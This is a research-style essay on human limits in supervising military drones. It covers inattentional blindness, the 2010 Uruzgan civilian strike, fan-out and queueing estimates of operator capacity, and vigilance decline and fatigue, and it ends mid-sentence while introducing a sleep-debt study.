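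People can look straight at something and not see it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known experiment, published by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in 1999, people watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players for about five seconds. Of 192 viewers, 46% did not notice. A heavier workload made noticing less likely, with 64% noticing when they kept one count and 45% when they kept separate counts of bounced and aerial passes. But more than a third of those with the easier count also missed the event, so inattentional blindness doesn't require overload.

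Expertise gives limited protection against missing unexpected objects. In a 2013 study, Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical growth. Twenty missed it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it. An operator searching video for rifles may likewise look at a child without noticing the child.

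A poor first look can also make an early interpretation hard to give up. In 1964, Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people photographs that came slowly into focus but stopped while still somewhat blurred. About 60% of viewers who started with a slightly blurred picture recognised it, against about a quarter of those who started with a very blurred one, although both groups finished with the same image. The second group had presumably started guessing earlier and then had to give up their guesses. Overload cannot explain this result, because the viewers had only one picture to look at, but it may explain why people with more to do fail to go back and check their first interpretation, as in the naval simulations where teams kept their first view of a track.

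### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, fired on three vehicles that a Predator drone crew had been following for more than three and a half hours. The passengers were civilians. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), which summarises Major General Timothy McHale's inquiry.

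A US special forces team and Afghan troops flew to the village of Khod before dawn to search for a bomb factory. They intercepted Taliban radio calls about gathering for an attack, and then an aircraft reported vehicles approaching from the north. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the next few hours from McHale's interviews and the cockpit transcript in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. His account shows how unevenly information reached the people involved.

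| | Watching | Reading | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone pilot and camera operator, Nevada | Infrared video, some colour after dawn | Chat window | Crew intercom; radio from the troops |
| Intelligence coordinator, Nevada | The same video | Chat from the analysts | Crew intercom |
| Video analysts, Florida | A poorer copy of the video; a digital map | Chat | No voice link to the crew or troops |
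| Air controller beside the ground commander, Khod | No video | No chat | The pilot's radio reports; translated Taliban calls |

Wickens's model predicts interference between reading chat and watching video. The teams at both ends divided the work. In Florida, one analyst watched while another typed, according to *Kill Chain*, a book extract published by HuffPost. In Nevada, the coordinator read important messages aloud so the pilot could listen instead of reading. Dividing the work could not widen the camera's view, which usually covered the lead pickup, whose visible passengers were all male, and part of the second vehicle. The women and children were mostly in the other two vehicles.

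At 0536 the analysts typed that at least one child was near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two children. The camera operator swore and said he doubted it. The pilot asked why the analysts were so quick to call children but not a rifle, then told the air controller about two "possible children". When the subject came up again about two hours later, the analysts reported an adolescent. *In Pursuit of 21st Century Distributed Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance Operations* (Downs, 2011) quotes a separate Air Force inquiry, which said that the drone crew changed the word "adolescents" to "teenagers", the troops took "teenagers" to mean military-aged males, and the crew agreed. The inquiry concluded that the analysts might have prevented the strike if they had been able to hear the pilot's radio calls.

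The crew also never gave the air controller the analysts' view of where the vehicles were heading. They had turned away from Khod by about 0700, and at 0710 the analysts typed that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area. The coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. When the analysts typed that the vehicles were too far from the troops to be outflanking them, he answered that American jets had spooked the drivers earlier. One of McHale's investigators estimated that the vehicles were about 5.5 km from the troops at the start and 15 km away when the helicopters fired.

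The New York Times reported in January 2011 that Air Force and Army officials considered information overload an underlying cause. The crew did have several conversations to follow at once, and people sometimes talked over one another on the radio. But the findings that U.S. Forces Afghanistan released do not mention overload. They blame inaccurate reporting by the drone crew, who "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was harmless, and command posts that failed to analyse the situation.

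The timeline mostly supports the official findings. An overloaded crew would probably miss messages, but this one read the warnings about children aloud and disputed them. It also had time to spare. The vehicles rarely exceeded 10 miles an hour and once stood still for more than half an hour, and the crew debated several times whether one of them was a Chevrolet, a Jeep or a Ford. Overload may have made one of the pilot's radio calls less precise, but it does not explain why the crew took the absence of visible rifles as evidence that the men were hiding them. That looks more like what the viewers of Bruner and Potter's blurred photographs did, with added pressure from the crew's desire to protect the troops and, as the transcript makes plain, to fire.

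At the special forces command post at Kandahar, the night duty officer woke none of his superiors and wrote nothing in the log for two hours after 0536. Inexperience explains this better than overload does. He had been in the job for three weeks with little training, and although he usually monitored eight to ten operations, this operation was the main one that night.

Two people who came to the video late reached opposite conclusions. A military lawyer at Kandahar read the chat, watched the feed and saw nothing to indicate hostile intent. A colonel at Bagram, whose staff had woken him with news of troops in contact with the enemy, thought the vehicles were closing in on Khod and pressed for a strike. He told investigators that he had missed an icon in the corner of the video that showed which way they were heading. The officers at Kandahar decided to have other helicopters stop and search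 the convoy, but the ground commander did not know this and ordered the attack. The helicopter crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in and around a white Toyota. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the inquiry blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias, and found that typing into a chat was the only way support teams could give further context to the people directing the strike.

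## How many systems one person can supervise

The drone over Uruzgan needed a pilot, a camera operator, an intelligence coordinator and a team of video analysts. Armed forces would like one person to supervise several drones instead. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said military drones normally needed at least one operator per aircraft, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating drone operations. Under US civil rules, a person also needs a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time. The argument for giving each operator more drones is that a drone on a planned route may need no attention for minutes at a time, which its operator could spend on other drones.

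### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to put it right. The estimate is

*FO = NT / IT + 1*

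Suppose an operator can leave each drone alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds to deal with it. While one drone works alone, the operator has time to deal with four others, so the fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5.

With five drones, however, this operator has no spare time, because each drone takes 30 seconds out of every 150, or 20% of the operator's time. The estimate holds only if the drones need help strictly in turn and the operator always knows which one is next.

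A designer can also raise the fan-out without getting more work done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to run into an obstacle. They add that interactions take more effort as the number of robots grows, partly because the operator has more to remember. Treating interaction time as a constant therefore makes large fleets look easier to supervise than they are.

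### Waiting for the operator

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a drone spends waiting for help (WT):

*FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1*

If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds before the operator turns to it, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3 (120/60 + 1).

A drone may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. To compare these two delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. The software had four versions, and three different people used each one. The simplest version listed the schedule as text, and the most automated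 version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits for the operator to notice a problem averaged 264 seconds. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so only their relative size is meaningful. Including the waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% even with the most automated software, which put operators on the loop for firing, and by as much as 67% with other versions.

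Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed when a drone needed help and the operator was inactive. An operator who had noticed the problem but was still thinking about it would also have been inactive, so their estimate of how long drones waited to be noticed may be too high. But the gap between this and other waiting time is large, which suggests that a faster interface would address only the smaller part of the delay.

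The operators who struggled most had software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. They kept trying to perfect the schedule, missed what the drones were doing and then faced several difficult problems at once. With three people per version, the result could be due to chance, but a planning aid could plausibly backfire this way.

### The operator as a queue

Queueing theory gives a rough idea of how delays grow. It treats the operator as a single server, like the only cashier in a shop. In the simplest model, the mean time from the start of an event until the operator has dealt with it is

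*T = S / (1 − ρ)*

where *S* is the mean time needed to handle an event and *ρ* is utilisation, the fraction of time the operator is busy with tasks. If an event takes 30 seconds on average:

| Utilisation | Mean wait before the operator starts | Mean time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 s | 60 s |
| 70% | 70 s | 100 s |
| 90% | 270 s | 300 s |

An operator who is busy 90% of the time does less than twice the work of one who is busy 50% of the time, but each event takes five times as long to finish, including the wait. This happens because events that arrive at random sometimes come close together, and a busy operator has little idle time to clear the backlog.

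These delays can make a veto ineffective. Suppose a system fires unless the operator objects within 30 seconds, and the operator reviews every case in order. At 70% utilisation, about half the cases in the model pass the deadline before the operator looks at them.

The model assumes that events arrive independently at a steady average rate and that most are quick to handle while a few take much longer. It also assumes that the operator takes them in the order they arrive and works at the same speed however long the queue is. Real operators can do better by taking urgent cases first, or worse by rushing and making mistakes.

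The model also assumes an unlimited supply of events, which exaggerates the delays for a small fleet, because a drone that is already waiting cannot generate another event. For the five drones in the fan-out example, a version of the model that allows for this gives a utilisation of 80% and a mean wait of 37 seconds, compared with 120 seconds from the simple formula at the same utilisation. Even the shorter wait brings the fan-out estimate below 3.

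Bursts have the opposite effect. Suppose five events arrive together every five minutes and each takes exactly 30 seconds to handle. The operator is busy half the time, as in the first row of the table, but the mean time to completion is 90 seconds instead of 60, and the last event in each burst isn't finished until 150 seconds after it arrives. Combat tends to produce bursts, since one jammer or one salvo can affect every drone at once, so an operator's average utilisation over a shift is a poor guide to delays during an attack.

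### Is 70% the limit?

Planners often quote 70% as the highest utilisation an operator can sustain. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies for this figure but did not test it. In one of those studies, which Cummings published with Stephanie Guerlain in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance was significantly worse with 16, and Cummings and Guerlain proposed 70% utilisation as the threshold for a serious decline. However, people with more missiles also had more to keep track of, so being busy may not itself have caused the decline.

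The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, a literature review that draws mostly on air traffic control and drones, inconsistently describes the 70% figure as the point where performance begins to fall, as the most a person can manage, and as the optimum. The review also counts monitoring as time when the operator is not busy, so an operator intently searching a video for a hidden vehicle would be counted as idle.

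The queueing formula gives no special reason to choose 70% either. If events take 30 seconds to handle, the mean time to completion is 75 seconds at 60% utilisation, 100 at 70% and 150 at 80%. The delay rises increasingly steeply, but with no sudden jump. A 70% limit is a reasonable rule of thumb for staffing, but when events have deadlines, it makes more sense to base the limit on the longest delay the task allows. For an air-defence crew with seconds to act, that limit could be far below 70%.

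### The cost of switching

An operator who turns from one drone to another has to recall where the second one is and what it was doing. Switching takes time even when the tasks are simple. In experiments that Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell published in 1995, people alternated between classifying letters and classifying digits. They responded more slowly after each switch, although they knew it was coming and sometimes had more than a second to prepare.

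Nobody has a good figure for how long a person takes to reorient after switching from one drone to another. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure this, but they could only tell from the cursor which drone a person was working on, not when that person had understood the new problem. Their interaction times therefore include an unknown amount of reorientation time, which better controls may not shorten.

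Interruptions also cause mistakes. In 2014 Erik Altmann and colleagues reported an experiment in which people had to keep their place in a repeating sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate of resuming at the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. An operator who answers an alert from another drone halfway through a weapons checklist could skip a check in the same way.

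### Experiments with several drones

The Defense Intelligence Agency's review concludes that one person can control 16 craft if the job is only to choose destinations, 7 if the job is moderately complex, and 4 if the craft differ and the tasks are complex. These limits are less certain than they look. The figure of 16 comes from the missile study, where performance fell at 16. The figure of 4 comes from a 2002 experiment by Heath Ruff and colleagues, in which 12 people controlled one, two or four simulated drones. Nobody controlled more than four, so the experiment could not establish that four was the maximum.

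Adding even a second drone can worsen an operator's performance. In a 2005 study by Stephen Dixon and colleagues, 36 licensed pilots used simulated Army drones to inspect assigned targets while looking for other targets on the way and watching for system failures. They found 92% of the other targets with one drone and 79% with two. An autopilot helped them find more of these targets, and audible alerts helped them notice failures sooner.

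*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested larger fleets with much more capable automation. Six experienced pilots wore headsets that displayed a miniature three-dimensional city. In separate seven-minute sessions, they supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The drones flew themselves, but pilots had to step in when one lost its GPS signal, and could also change routes. The researchers paused each session three times to ask the pilots what was happening.

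| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Whether 15 drones were too many depends on which measure matters. The pilots lost track of individual drones when the fleet grew to somewhere between 5 and 10, but the fleet inspected more points in total with every increase in size. The pilots may not have caused the lower output per drone at 15. The buildings had only 532 points to inspect, so the drones may have been running out of points, which Olsen and Goodrich call task saturation.

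Before the main study, Xu and colleagues estimated a fan-out of 10.6 drones per pilot. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds. At those rates, 10 drones would keep a pilot busy 94% of the time, and 15 would need more time than the pilot had. The pilots coped with 15 by giving up on improving routes and dealing mainly with alerts. One said that five would be comfortable in the real world but "15 I only do in a simulator". Xu and colleagues regard 10.6 as an upper bound and 5 to 10 as the practical range. The study used six pilots on a carefully planned civilian task, so even that range may not apply to combat.

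### Commanding a swarm as a group

Fan-out assumes that the operator deals with robots one at a time. A swarm operator can give a job to a whole group and let software divide the work among the robots. DARPA tried this in its OFFSET programme, in which teams sent large numbers of small drones and ground robots into mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied two commanders who took turns at the final exercise, in November 2021. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, the commander would select a building to surveil, and software would choose suitable robots nearby.

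An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds, mainly from wearable sensors. It classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or roughly half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams told Oregon State University that overload occurred frequently, for a few minutes at a time, and that the commanders still completed their missions.

The result is impressive, but both commanders had helped to develop the system. The algorithm that estimated workload was trained on a different task, a simulation of supervising one remotely piloted aircraft, and its values for visual workload came from a model, not from measurements. The overload figure could therefore be much too high or much too low.

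One person did not do all the work, either. The team wrote mission plans in advance, and other people changed batteries and walked through the launch area to reactivate drones that the simulated enemy had disabled. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another OFFSET team describes a system that split the human work into five roles. The commander planned the mission, and a separate operator gave the swarm its orders.

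The exercise also removed the hardest judgment in a real attack, which is identifying who or what is a threat. Nobody had to decide whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle or a spade, because the robots' cameras could read coded tags that identified hostile fighters, civilians and explosives. One person directed about 100 robots under these conditions.

Swarms also change size as robots fail or return. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. After a small reduction in swarm size, ratings tended to stay higher than when the size had not changed, as if the earlier workload lingered. After a small increase, they tended to be the same or lower. Changes of eight or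 more drones removed this pattern, but participants were less accurate after an increase of that size. Hunt and colleagues suggest using large changes to "shock" operators out of lingering workload. Their accuracy results support this only for reductions, so large sudden increases seem unwise.

### Why no single number fits

One vehicle can be harder to supervise than another, so a rule that only counts vehicles can treat unequal jobs as equal. In the study that tested vibrating vests, Wang and colleagues also compared a self-driving car with a drone. With screens alone, participants' ratings of their own situation awareness averaged 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, and their NASA-TLX workload was about 15% higher with the drone. They reported giving the drone more attention but understanding its situation less well. The difference may reflect the complexity of the scene more than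 the type of vehicle, because hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, compared with 8 positions around the car.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model for estimating how many vehicles one person can supervise that is more accurate than the usual models based on neglect time. But any estimate depends on how often the vehicles need help, how long helping takes and how much delay is acceptable, and all of these can change during a single flight.

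Suppose a drone in transit needs 20 seconds of attention after every 10 minutes of flying on its own. The original formula gives a fan-out of 31. Over a target, the same drone might need two minutes of careful checking after every minute on its own, which gives a fan-out of 1.5. An operator with ten of these drones would have little to do for most of the flight but would be overloaded as soon as two reached their targets together.

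## Why detection declines over long watches and with lost sleep

Between busy periods, an operator may have to watch for hours for something that never happens. People are bad at this even when lives depend on it. During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay by radar for German submarines, which appeared as small blips. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, these observers were well trained and motivated, but missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

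### Mackworth's clock

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth devised. A six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one step every second. Occasionally it moved two steps at once, which the participant had to report. Each half-hour had 12 double steps spread over about 20 minutes, then 10 minutes with none. Double steps made up just over half a percent of all movements, according to PsyToolkit, a website for running psychology experiments.

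The participants were British servicemen, and some watched for two hours. They detected about 84% of the signals in the first half-hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth, so most of the decline came early. Men who took a half-hour break after the first half-hour recovered completely. In another version, participants were urged by telephone after an hour to try harder, and their detection rate rose sharply. In a third, a second display showed an aircraft entering a "danger zone", where the men had been told to expect more signals, but this made no difference to their detection rate.

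The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or the slowing of response, as time on watch increases. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies that used simple visual signals. For stationary signals, such as a brief spot of light, the loss was small and almost all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. Moving signals led to larger losses, which Teichner attributed partly to tired eyes. On very demanding tasks, performance can start to fall within the first few minutes.

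These curves are averages. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the theories, points out that individuals rarely follow them closely. A commander therefore can't assume that every operator is reliable for 20 minutes and unreliable after 30.

### Missing a signal and declining to report it

An operator may fail to report a signal because it looks like noise, or because it looks suspicious but not suspicious enough. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each event gives the operator some amount of evidence. Real signals give more on average than harmless events, but the two overlap. The operator reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion, which is the amount they require before reporting. Sensitivity is how well they can tell signal from noise, and researchers calculate it as

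*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

where *H* is the hit rate (the share of real signals reported) and *F* is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events reported). The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. On the same scale, the criterion is *k = −z(F)*, measured from the average harmless event.

Suppose an operator starts a watch with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, and an hour later has only 78% hits. Comparing the false alarm rates at the two times helps show whether the operator has become worse at telling signals from noise or more reluctant to report them.

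| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 78% | 1.6% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 78% | 5% | 2.4 | 1.6 |

In the second row, the operator can distinguish signals as well as before but wants more evidence before reporting one. Encouraging them to report doubtful cases would return both hits and false alarms to their earlier levels. In the third row, the same encouragement would raise false alarms above 5%.

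This method works badly when people make hardly any false alarms, as is usual in vigilance experiments. A participant who makes only one false alarm in the first half-hour can hardly make fewer later, so a stricter criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, suggest a different task to avoid this problem. People watch a stream of images, most of which last 800 milliseconds, and respond to the one in ten that lasts 1,120. Performance drops within three minutes, so researchers can repeat the test many times in one session. But participants make few false alarms on this task too, and researchers would still have to raise the number with instructions or rewards.

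*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field's first 75 years, describes how psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about which change causes the decline. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people's criterion became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that their sensitivity fell. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman offered a compromise. He had people listen for target sounds at 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Their criterion became stricter in every condition, but their sensitivity fell only when the sounds came at the faster rate and listeners had to compare each one with their memory of earlier ones.

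A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in most of 138 experimental conditions. David Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that much of this decline could be only apparent, caused by low false-alarm rates. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals and mixed in words for other creatures to draw more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to these two kinds of word, people's criterion for responding still became stricter, but their sensitivity did not fall.

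In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani varied the strength of the signals to distinguish a stricter criterion, which makes people miss mainly weak signals, from lapses of attention, which make them miss strong ones too. They found that over time people adopted a stricter criterion, lapsed more often and became less sensitive, but later studies using the same method found solid evidence only for the first two changes. Those two are therefore the best supported, though a real loss of sensitivity probably also occurs, mostly when events come fast or are hard to tell apart.

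### When real signals are rare

A stricter criterion can be a sensible response to rare signals. Suppose an operator with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate checks 1,000 cases, 5 of which contain a real fault. On average, the operator reports 4.5 of the 5 faults and about 50 of the 995 harmless cases, so about 8% of the alerts are real. With the stricter criterion in the table, the operator reports 3.9 faults and 16 harmless cases. The share of real alerts rises to about 20%, but the average number of missed faults also rises, from 0.5 to 1.1.

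Signal detection theory also gives the best criterion for a known balance of costs. The operator should report a fault when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a fault as from a harmless case, where

*β = (harmless cases / faults) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)*

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, β is 995/5, or 199. An operator who followed this rule with the original sensitivity would make the fewest mistakes overall but find fewer than two of the five faults. The operator should report whichever answer the evidence favours only if a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm. Telling an operator only to "be accurate" is therefore likely to lead to many missed faults.

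People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. The effect depends on how rare targets are, so it can occur without a long watch.

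Some of these misses were keypress errors. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed that people who had become used to answering "no" often pressed the key too soon, and that most of the effect disappeared when they could correct their last answer. In later experiments with more difficult pictures, the effect persisted even when people could make corrections.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2013 Karla Evans and colleagues reported adding mammograms with known results to the normal work of a breast-screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer. An air-defence operator who sees thousands of harmless tracks for every attack is in a similar and probably worse position, because the radiologists saw real cancers regularly.

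### What causes the decline

One explanation is that people gradually learn how rare the signals are and become less ready to report them. Practice sessions usually contain plenty of signals, so participants start the watch expecting too many and report too readily. Angus Craig examined 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. It explains well why people adopt a stricter criterion, but not why they lapse. It also doesn't explain why a break restored the performance of Mackworth's participants, who were unlikely to have forgotten how rare the signals were.

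Helton and Russell (2015) write in *Rest is best* that resource depletion is the most popular theory among vigilance researchers. According to this theory, continuous watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. They tested the theory on 266 students, who watched small ovals flash on a screen and pressed a key if one appeared 25 mm from the centre instead of 20 mm. After just under two minutes, one group rested for about the same time, another watched for a particular letter, and the third carried on with the ovals. All three groups then did the original task again.

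| Activity in the interval | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms |
| Watching for letters | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms |
| Carrying on with the ovals | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms |

On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The benefit of rest and the response times fit the theory. But the theory also predicts that switching to letters does less harm than carrying on, whereas sensitivity fell by almost the same amount in both groups. The scale is also a problem, because McCarley and colleagues have shown in simulations that scores on it can fall when only the criterion changes.

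Mackworth's telephone call is harder for the theory to explain. If his participants had used up their resources, a message telling them to try harder shouldn't have helped much. Navon's objection that resource theories are circular also applies.

Mindlessness theories attribute the decline to monotony, which leads people to stop engaging with the task and respond automatically or think about something else. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025) provides some of the best evidence. In a ten-minute online test, 310 students pressed a key for every digit except 3. The test paused 15 times for them to report where their attention had been. Accuracy fell by about 7% and reported mind wandering rose by about 26%. Students whose mind wandering rose more also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two changes.

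Even at the end, however, the average rating was about 1.8 on a scale from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task). The students were also pressing a key almost constantly, nearly the opposite of a quiet radar watch. Students with more interest and motivation reported a smaller increase in mind wandering, but their accuracy fell just as much. Mindlessness also can't easily explain why harder tasks often lead to steeper declines. In a 2019 experiment, jumping spiders' detection rate also fell, from about 57% to 40% in roughly 12 minutes, and boredom seems an unlikely reason.

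Thomson and colleagues tried to combine the two views in their 2015 resource-control theory. They proposed that people's resources stay constant but their minds wander by default, and that people gradually lose the control needed to keep those resources on the task. On this account, performance declines on hard tasks because they need most of the resources, and on easy tasks because people devote too little control to them. In a 2022 experiment by Fernando Luna and colleagues, performance declined under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, as the theory would suggest. A later experiment failed to repeat the result.

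The theory's main weakness is that it doesn't clearly explain why control should fade. Robert Kurzban and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that people constantly weigh the task against other things they could be doing, mostly without awareness. This would explain why the telephone message worked. But in a 2019 study by Leon Reteig and colleagues, offering a reward during a long task improved performance only briefly, which suggests that motivation explains only part of the decline.

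Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett pointed out in 1963 that observers may simply stop paying attention for a while, as when they look away, daydream or doze. Suppose the operator with 90% hits and 5% false alarms is not paying attention for 13% of the watch. Hits fall to 78% and false alarms to 4.3%. The formula then gives a sensitivity of 2.5 instead of 2.9, even though the operator distinguishes signals as well as ever when attentive. Lapses could therefore explain some of the apparent loss of sensitivity. They don't rule out the other theories, because exhaustion, boredom and weak control could all cause lapses.

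The theories disagree about whether moving an operator to another screen would help. If watching uses up a resource, the move brings little relief, but if monotony causes the decline, it might be enough. Helton and Russell's results favour the resource explanation, but only for tasks lasting a few minutes.

### Symbols, drones and boredom

Most operators today spend more time interpreting symbols and text than looking for faint blips. See and colleagues found that sensitivity declined on tasks with letters and numbers as well as on sensory ones. In an early simulation of air traffic control, 52 people watched 16 aircraft symbols for two hours and reported occasional changes in the text beside the symbols. They took longer to notice the changes as the session went on.

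Experiments have found contradictory effects from adding more things to watch. Jerison found in 1963 that people monitoring three displays got worse from the first signal onward. In the same decade, Jack Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although the participants missed signals throughout. A crew whose performance holds steady all night may therefore have been missing signals since the start.

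Wohleber's experiment on drone supervision comes closer to military work. For two hours, 131 people supervised several simulated drones under a low workload, with automation helping them classify targets and count symbols. Accuracy on the harder of the two surveillance tasks declined over time, especially when the automation was unreliable. Participants also relied on the automation less as that task went on, contrary to what we would expect if they had become complacent about it.

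In a 2006 study of US Air Force Predator crews, 92% reported moderate to total boredom. Boredom leads people to look for something else to do. In 2013 Mary Cummings and colleagues published a study of a four-hour simulation in which one person supervised several unmanned vehicles that rarely needed help. The best performer watched the display more than anyone else, but the next best were distracted for about 30% of the time, reading, eating or checking their phones. They could still do well because the simulation left long gaps between events. In air defence, a similar distraction could use up all the time available for a decision.

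### Do laboratory declines happen in real work?

Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that psychologists create the vigilance decrement by making people do a pointless job that they cannot leave. Participants in these experiments are often students with a few minutes' practice. Teichner complained in 1972 that participants in published studies had practiced far too little for researchers to separate the effects of a long watch from those of learning and lost motivation. Some participants did better during the watch than in the test beforehand.

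Real tasks can also differ greatly from Mackworth's clock. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth’s clock to the open road*, listed 18 features of the classic experiments, such as isolation, rare signals and a prolonged task, and looked for them in 69 tasks from research on driver vigilance. On average, they could confirm only 36% of the features in the driving tasks themselves, but nearly half went unreported, so the true overlap may be higher. Studies stated a signal rate for only 21% of their driving tasks, so it is hard to know whether the drivers were waiting for rare events.

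A large British trial gives the strongest evidence that laboratory findings of declining vigilance don't simply carry over to real work. In 2016 Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported on breast screening of almost 1.2 million women, in which two readers examined each set of mammograms. For half the batches, the second reader read the cases in the opposite order from the first, so that if both grew less vigilant, they would do so on different cases. Reversing the order made no difference to how many cancers they found. These readers were experts, worked at their own pace and could stop for a rest.

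*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* replies to Hancock that people supervising automated cars do get slower or less accurate at noticing critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. A console operator is more like these drivers than like the radiologist, because operators and drivers can't choose when the next event comes. The safest conclusion is that a decline is likely when an operator has to watch continuously for unpredictable signals that arrive at a pace set by the system. Nobody can reliably convert the percentages from Mackworth's clock into a figure for a Patriot crew. The prevalence effect is a firmer finding for experts than this decline, because Evans and colleagues measured it in practising radiologists.

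### Fatigue from lost sleep

A rested person can suffer a vigilance decrement after half an hour and recover with a short break. Fatigue from lost sleep is a separate process, and a break from the screen doesn't remove it. Tired people's vigilance also declines faster during a task.

Fatigue depends first on how long a person has been awake. In 1997 Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid kept 40 people awake for 28 hours and tested their hand-eye coordination. After 17 hours they performed about as badly as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, and after 24 hours as badly as people at about 0.10%, which is above most legal limits for driving.

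The body clock also affects alertness, which is lowest in the last hours of the night, roughly between 3 and 6 a.m., even in people who have slept well beforehand. When someone starts working nights, their body clock stays on daytime hours for days, so they also sleep badly in the daytime. Waking a rested colleague does not solve the problem immediately. When British naval researchers woke sailors at night and tested them within about 15 minutes, the sailors' reactions, arithmetic and coordination were all well below daytime levels.

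People build up a sleep debt when they sleep too little for several nights in a row. Researchers usually measure its effect with the psychomotor vigilance test, which David Dinges and John Powell introduced in 1985. The participant watches a screen for ten minutes and presses a button whenever a running timer appears, at irregular intervals of a few seconds. A response that takes half a second or longer counts as a lapse. The test is useful because people hardly improve with practice, and even a three-minute version can detect lost sleep. The test measures only alertness, since the participant has nothing to identify or decide.

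In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published a well-known experiment on sleep debt. They assigned 35 adults to 8, 6 or 4 hours in bed each night for two weeks, and kept 13 others awake for three days.

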